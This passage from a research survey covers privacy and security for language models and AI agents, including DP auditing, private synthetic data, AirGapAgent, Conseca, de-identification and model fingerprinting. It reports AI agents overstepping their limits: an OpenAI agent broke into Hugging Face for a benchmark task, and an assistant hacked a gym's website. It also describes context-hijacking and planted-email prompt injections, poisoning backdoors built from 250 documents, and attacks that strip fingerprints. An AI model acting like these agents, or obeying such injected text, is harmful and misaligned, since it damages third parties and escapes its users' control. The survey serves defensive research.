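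Part of that gap comes from the statistics. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the method falls short even for plain Gaussian noise with the best possible settings. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trace this to the yes-or-no guesses, which don't record how strongly each canary stood out. They keep the full scores and fit one bell curve to the canaries in the data and another to those left out, much as Andrew and colleagues had done with angles. On CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 8, they measured about 6.7. An improved guessing method by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri reached 4.7, and the original one reached 3.3. The 6.7 figure depends on the scores following bell curves and on access to every noisy training step, which an outsider rarely has.

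Strong guarantees remain hard to check. In *Detectability without Interference* (2026), the one-run bounds at ε = 1 were close to zero for every type of canary and varied a lot between runs. A developer who promised ε = 1 and delivered ε = 2 could well pass such an audit.

Google's JAX-Privacy library includes auditing methods by Nasr and colleagues, Steinke and colleagues, and Mahloujifar and colleagues. The list that McKenna and colleagues give includes neither of the two methods Oh co-wrote. Google used the library to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, and *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) also mentions internal production systems. The list shows which audits are available to Google's developers, but not which ones they ran on each product.

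### Where privacy meets resistance to poisoning

One type of canary in the study by Pillutla and colleagues was a poisoned example, because an example that changes the model a lot is easy to detect. Privacy and resistance to poisoning both require that single records have little influence, but a method that provides one may not provide the other. A filter such as SPECTRE examines all the data to decide which records look odd, so its decisions can reveal something about a record. Adding noise protects privacy, but by itself it doesn't stop a group of false records from shifting an average.

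*Robust and Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2021), by Liu, Kong, Kakade and Oh, introduced PRIME, the first efficient algorithm to estimate an average both robustly and privately for a wide range of data. Like SPECTRE, it finds directions with too much variance and removes the points responsible, but it also adds noise to what it computes from the data. Each use of the data weakens the privacy guarantee, so PRIME examines many directions at once to keep the number of rounds small. A second algorithm in the paper needs less data, about as much as a private estimate would need without robustness, but its running time grows exponentially.

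Liu, Kong and Oh went further in *Differential privacy and robust statistics in high dimensions* (2021) by using robust statistics to provide privacy. A robust summary changes very little when one record changes, so a little randomness can hide the change. Their method also covers linear regression and covariance, but it is again too slow for large problems.

*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022), by Hopkins and colleagues, and *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023), by Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, later made the connection general. The median age of 1,001 customers, all under 100, illustrates their shared idea. Each possible answer from 0 to 120 gets a score, the smallest number of records that must change to make it the median. The algorithm then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to a weight of e^(−ε · score / 2). Changing one record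 moves each score by at most 1, so each weight, and the sum of the weights, changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). No probability therefore changes by more than a factor of e^ε. The answer is also accurate. Making the median 100 would require changing 501 records, so at ε = 0.1 that answer has only about 10^-11 times the weight of the true median. The same method works for other robust estimators, but scoring every possible answer is rarely feasible when each answer is a long list of numbers.

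*Privacy Induces Robustness* (2022) covers the opposite direction. If a private estimator hardly ever fails on clean data, it still rarely fails after a few records are corrupted, because when δ = 0, changing k records multiplies the probability of failure by at most e^(kε).

That factor grows too fast for the bound to protect a language model. At ε = 1 and k = 250, the number of documents that sufficed in the 2025 poisoning study, the factor is about 10^108, so the bound rules out nothing. Even an extremely strict guarantee would not be enough, because any ε above 0.018 would allow a backdoor that used 250 records to raise a bad behaviour from 1% to 94%. A δ greater than zero weakens the bound further. Private training might still hinder such an attack, since it limits the effect of each poisoned example and adds noise, but a developer would have to establish that by experiment.

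### Replacing users' instructions with synthetic ones

Companies improve their chatbots by collecting users' instructions, paying people to write or rate answers, and training on the results. Private training would limit what the chatbot memorises, but the workers would still read the original instructions, including any medical or financial details.

Synthetic text can also leak information about the private text it replaces. Mitchell and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model on Enron emails mixed with canaries and had it write 100,000 new emails. They then trained a second model on the new emails alone. From this second model, they could tell which canaries had been in the original data and could complete the text of some of them. The attack was considerably weaker than one on the original model.

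In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, co-written with Oh, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) therefore apply the formal guarantee to a language model that generates synthetic instructions. They train this model on the real instructions with differential privacy. Later use of a private procedure's output cannot weaken its guarantee, so workers can read the synthetic instructions and developers can train on them freely. The researchers then filter the synthetic instructions so that their overall mix resembles that of the real ones.

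Yu and colleagues tested the synthetic instructions in supervised training, where a model imitates example answers, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where it learns from people's ratings. In both, the results were comparable to those from real instructions. With supervised training, the models also outperformed leading open models of the time such as Vicuna. Yu and colleagues describe the filter as crucial to these results, which suggests that unfiltered synthetic instructions would have given worse ones. A person's protection also depends on what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers each instruction separately, someone who typed 50 of them has much weaker protection than the stated ε suggests.

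## Can AI agents' data and released models be protected from misuse?

Private training doesn't protect the records that a user later gives to an AI agent for a task. An agent that books a table has to give the restaurant the user's real phone number, so its output has to depend on a single record, which differential privacy prevents. Adding random noise to the data first, as in the coin-flip survey, wouldn't work because the restaurant can't call a number with random digits. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) treats leaks during a task as a separate risk from memorised training data.

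### Which facts may an agent share?

An agent needs a way to decide which facts it can share with whom. Many researchers start from contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum, now at Cornell Tech, published in 2004. Under this theory, sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person gave it.

Suppose an agent is booking a doctor's appointment. The clinic asks which medicines the user takes, and the agent answers. If the clinic then asks for her bank balance, the agent should refuse, although it could properly give it to her mortgage adviser. The theory describes each transfer by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms, such as confidentiality. Changing any of these can make a proper disclosure improper.

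Attackers can exploit this flexibility. A model should never explain how to build a bomb, but there is nearly always some setting in which a medical record may be shared, so an attacker only has to make the agent act as if it were in that setting.

### AirGapAgent

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, call this attack context hijacking. Oh was one of the eight authors, all at Google. In one example, an agent is booking a restaurant table when the other party says that aliens have invaded and that the user must reveal her age to save the Earth. The model treated the story as true and approved the disclosure in one run, but identified it as a likely scam in another.

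The defence uses two models. Let t be the task, q the outsider's question and U the user's data. An ordinary agent A produces its answer from all three, as A(q, t, U), so a persuasive question can extract anything in U. AirGapAgent instead computes

A(q, t, M(t, U))

where M is a separate model, the minimizer, that selects the data needed for the task before the outsider says anything. The question q does not appear inside M, so no story about aliens can influence the selection. The outsider may still fool A, but A holds only what M passed on. In the clinic example, M would pass on the medicines and withhold the bank balance. If the clinic has a good reason to ask for something else, the agent puts the request to the user, who can approve that one item.

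To test the design, the researchers had Google's Gemini Ultra model invent 20 people with 26 facts each, such as age, allergies and religion. They wrote eight tasks and used Gemini to label which facts suited each task, then checked the labels by hand. The main test used the 20 facts and six tasks with the clearest answers. The outsider asked for one fact in one message, either plainly or with an invented justification. The table shows how often each agent protected facts it should not share.

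| Model | Ordinary agent, plain question | Ordinary agent, hijacking | AirGapAgent, plain question | AirGapAgent, hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 97.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 97.0% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 95.7% | 90.9% |

The extra protection made the agents somewhat less helpful. When asked plain questions, the Gemini Ultra agent shared 98.9% of the facts the task called for without the minimizer and 88.7% with it.

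These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The argument for the design holds up better, because a model can't copy out a fact it never received, however capable or easy to manipulate it is, though it can still guess. In a test with all 26 facts and all eight tasks, AirGapAgent protected 93% of the private facts under attack. But that score counts a fact as protected whenever the minimizer withheld it, even if the agent then picked the right answer from a list, which it did about 32% of the time. When the agent had to write its own answers, the score was 84%. One fact can also reveal another, since many email addresses contain their owner's name.

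The design depends heavily on a precise description of the task. When the researchers told the agent only the general area, such as "health care", average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without an attack. For booking a flu vaccination, it fell from 99.7% to 56.7%. In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi, Suciu and colleagues also identify unclear context as a crucial barrier to good judgements about sharing. People often give assistants vague instructions, so this weakness would matter in practice.

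The minimizer can also make mistakes when the task is clear. It withheld the user's weekly hours of exercise in only 40% of the cases where it should have. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, Gemini's label allowed a recruiter to ask about holiday preferences, with the justification that employers need certainty when they schedule shifts. The labels include no input from real users about what they would have wanted.

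A more basic assumption is that all of the user's own data is trustworthy. That holds for a list of 26 facts, but not for an inbox, because anyone can send an email to it. A minimizer that reads the inbox can encounter a hostile message before the conversation begins.

### Controlling what agents do

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), both at Google, describe Conseca, a later design that keeps hostile messages away from the model that sets the rules. It covers an agent's actions as well as its disclosures. A language model writes a security policy for each task using the user's request and some information that the developer trusts, such as file names and colleagues' addresses, but not the contents of emails. Ordinary code then checks every action against the policy, so persuasive wording in a message has no effect on the check.

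For the request "respond to any urgent work emails", the policy might let the agent send mail only from the user's account, to addresses at her company, and with "urgent" in the subject line. It would forbid deleting anything, because the task doesn't require it. The model also writes a short reason for each rule, which the user or an auditor can read.

In a small trial with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent completed 12 of 20 office tasks on average with Conseca and 14 with no policy. It completed none under a fixed policy that blocked every change to files or mail. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email that told the agent to forward messages about security flaws. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do whatever her urgent emails requested.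 An attacker could exploit that exception by marking a message "urgent".

Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the model that writes the policy may misunderstand the user's wishes or the relevant social norms. They also acknowledge that, because the model can't read the emails, it can't predict which actions a request such as "do what my manager's email asks" will need. Letting it read the emails would allow it to predict those actions, but would also bring back the original problem.

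Interest in the problem now extends beyond Google. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026), which cites AirGapAgent, had funding from Microsoft, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the US Office of Naval Research. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposals that let users set limits on an agent. None fully achieved all three qualities they looked for: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't rely on an AI's judgement.

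Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most either interrupted the user with frequent requests for approval or let an AI reviewer decide, with little explanation. The researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

### Google's 2026 report on agents

Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, published in October 2026, reports on a workshop Google held in New York the previous November. Oh and Nissenbaum are among its 66 authors. The report argues that agents must understand the norms of each situation and that something must hold them to those norms. Park's (2026) Korean summary, *Google이 공개한 AI 에이전트 프라이버시와 보안의 51가지 이슈에 대한 워크숍 보고서*, explains the conflict behind this. Security engineers normally give a program as little access as possible, but an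 agent becomes more useful with more data and more powers.

Older safeguards also work poorly for agents. An agent receives instructions in ordinary language, mixed with the text it is working on, so it can't cleanly separate commands from data. It plans as it goes, so testers can't check every path in advance. It may also pass parts of the job to other agents, each of which asks for approval, until the user starts approving requests without reading them.

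The report's main proposal is a contextual policy engine, which checks each action before the agent carries it out and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Conseca is an early, partial example. The report proposes combining such engines with better-trained models and clearer user controls, because no single layer is likely to be enough.

It also argues that an agent should judge outsiders' instructions by whether the resulting action suits the setting, rather than ignore them all. For example, if a comment on a children's website asks visitors not to swear, an agent that posts there should comply.

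By this standard, an agent can fail without an attacker. The report cites two examples from 2026. In July, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to complete a benchmark task. In August, an assistant in Australia hacked a gym's website to book its user a class. Both agents were pursuing the goals they had been given. A policy engine might have blocked these actions, but only if the agents could not bypass it.

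The report mainly lists 51 open problems and gives no performance figures. In posts during the month of the workshop, Bagdasarian (2025) named several questions for future work: how to establish what is appropriate in a given situation, which datasets would test this, and which agent is right when several interact and disagree. He considers the threats "unsolvable in general" but thinks policies for each situation can reduce them.

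The question about norms is probably the hardest, since every design above relies on a model's estimate of what people consider proper. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that one instruction can set off actions across several services, each with its own norms, which makes the right norms hard to identify beforehand. Researchers still disagree about whether contextual integrity needs revision for agents or only better methods of applying it.

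### Why removing names is not enough

A simpler precaution is to delete names, addresses and other identifiers before sharing text. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argued that this can't guarantee privacy, because whether a passage is sensitive depends on its context. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025), which Oh co-authored, measured how much private information remains after such deletions.

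The attacker has the cleaned dataset and knows three facts about one person, perhaps from social media. The researchers reworded these facts so that he couldn't simply look for identical phrases. He searches for the record that best matches them. A language model then compares that record with the person's original, claim by claim, and scores how much of the original he could learn from it.

One test used patient descriptions from MedQA, a collection of practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. After Microsoft's Azure tool removed the identifiers, the attacker could still infer 74% of the information, compared with 85% when nothing was removed. The tool deleted names and dates but left the history of the illness, the patient's habits and the test results, which identify a patient and are also the facts worth protecting. The exam patients are fictional, so the study exposed nobody,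 but real records may be easier or harder to match.

Xin and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write synthetic records in place of the real ones. These still revealed 48% of the information. Adding differential privacy during training reduced this to about 10%, even at ε = 1,024. Differential privacy guarantees practically nothing at that ε, so the improvement came from the noise itself, much as in the audits of next-word models.

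The private records were also nearly useless for answering the exam questions. A model given them was right 42% of the time, compared with 44% with no patient description and 69% with the original records. A better generator than GPT-2 might produce much more useful records. The private synthetic instructions of Yu and colleagues, for example, trained chatbots about as well as real ones. But chatbot training needs only a realistic mix of requests, while a medical question depends on the details of one patient, which differential privacy is designed to hide.

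### Fingerprints for released models

A minimizer or a policy engine can't control a model once its weights are public. Much of Oh's work on released models has the more modest aim of recognising copies by their fingerprints.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) examines how many of these secret questions and answers a model can hold. To check a suspect service, the owner asks it some of the questions and counts the matching answers. Five of the seven authors, including Oh, listed Sentient as an affiliation.

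The questions have to look ordinary, or a dishonest host could filter them out. The answers have to be unusual enough that another model wouldn't give them, but training a model to give thousands of absurd answers to ordinary questions damages it. The researchers therefore choose answers that are sensible but uncommon. Suppose a question asks what to drink on a hot day, and the model's most likely answers are water (50%), lemonade (20%) and tea (12%). The method skips the top answers until their combined probability reaches at least 80%, which here rules out all three. It then picks at random from the next three, say juice, milk and cider. If it picks cider, the owner trains the model to answer "cider". During training, the researchers also repeatedly move the model's weights back towards their original values and mix in text that the original model wrote.

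In this way they added 24,576 fingerprints to the eight-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B without significantly lowering its scores on standard tests. Earlier methods could add a few hundred at most before performance suffered. Some fingerprints survive further training. When the researchers added 8,192 and then trained the model on a common set of instructions, more than 60% still worked. Of 1,024 fingerprints, 77% survived, compared with 9% when the answers were random words.

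Large numbers make the evidence stronger. Since the owner picks each answer at random from three candidates, an unrelated model should match at most a third of the time. If the owner asks M questions and claims the model when more than m answers match, the probability of a false claim is at most

exp(−(2/M) · (m − M/3)²)

With 20 questions and a threshold of 15, this is about 1 in 1,000. With 100 questions and a threshold of 75, it is below 1 in 10^15. The owner also needs spare questions, because one may become public once she has used it as proof.

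If each customer gets a copy of the model with a different set of fingerprints, the owner can trace a leak to its source. Several customers might pool their copies to avoid being traced. To counter this, Nasery and colleagues put each fingerprint in a random selection of copies, so that all the conspirators' copies have some fingerprints in common. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and groups of three conspirators, about 500 fingerprints per copy were enough to identify at least one conspirator almost every time.

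A fingerprint is technically a backdoor that the model's owner adds for their own use, with the secret question as its trigger. The result is therefore also a warning, though Nasery and colleagues don't present it as one. If an owner can hide thousands of harmless responses in a model without affecting its test scores, and many survive further training, then good test scores are poor evidence that a downloaded model has no hidden harmful responses.

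A fingerprint that survives ordinary training may not survive a deliberate attack. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) considers a host who tries to avoid recognition. Oh and Viswanath co-wrote both papers. Previous evaluations had mostly covered harmless changes, such as further training or merging two models. With attacks tailored to each scheme's weaknesses, the researchers completely defeated ten recently proposed fingerprinting schemes, and the models remained highly useful afterwards. They urge designers to plan for a hostile host from the start. Until a design withstands such a host, the absence of a match doesn't show that a model is original, though a match is good evidence of copying.

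Even a fingerprint that nobody could defeat would only prove ownership. It might help a company enforce a licence, and a customer who knows that his copy is traceable may be more careful with it. But the owner has to query a suspect model to check for the fingerprint, and she can't query a copy that someone runs on his own computer to write fraudulent emails. The fingerprint also doesn't make the model worse at fraud. Limiting what a downloaded model can do requires changing its abilities, as *Deep Ignorance* does by removing hazardous biology from the training data.
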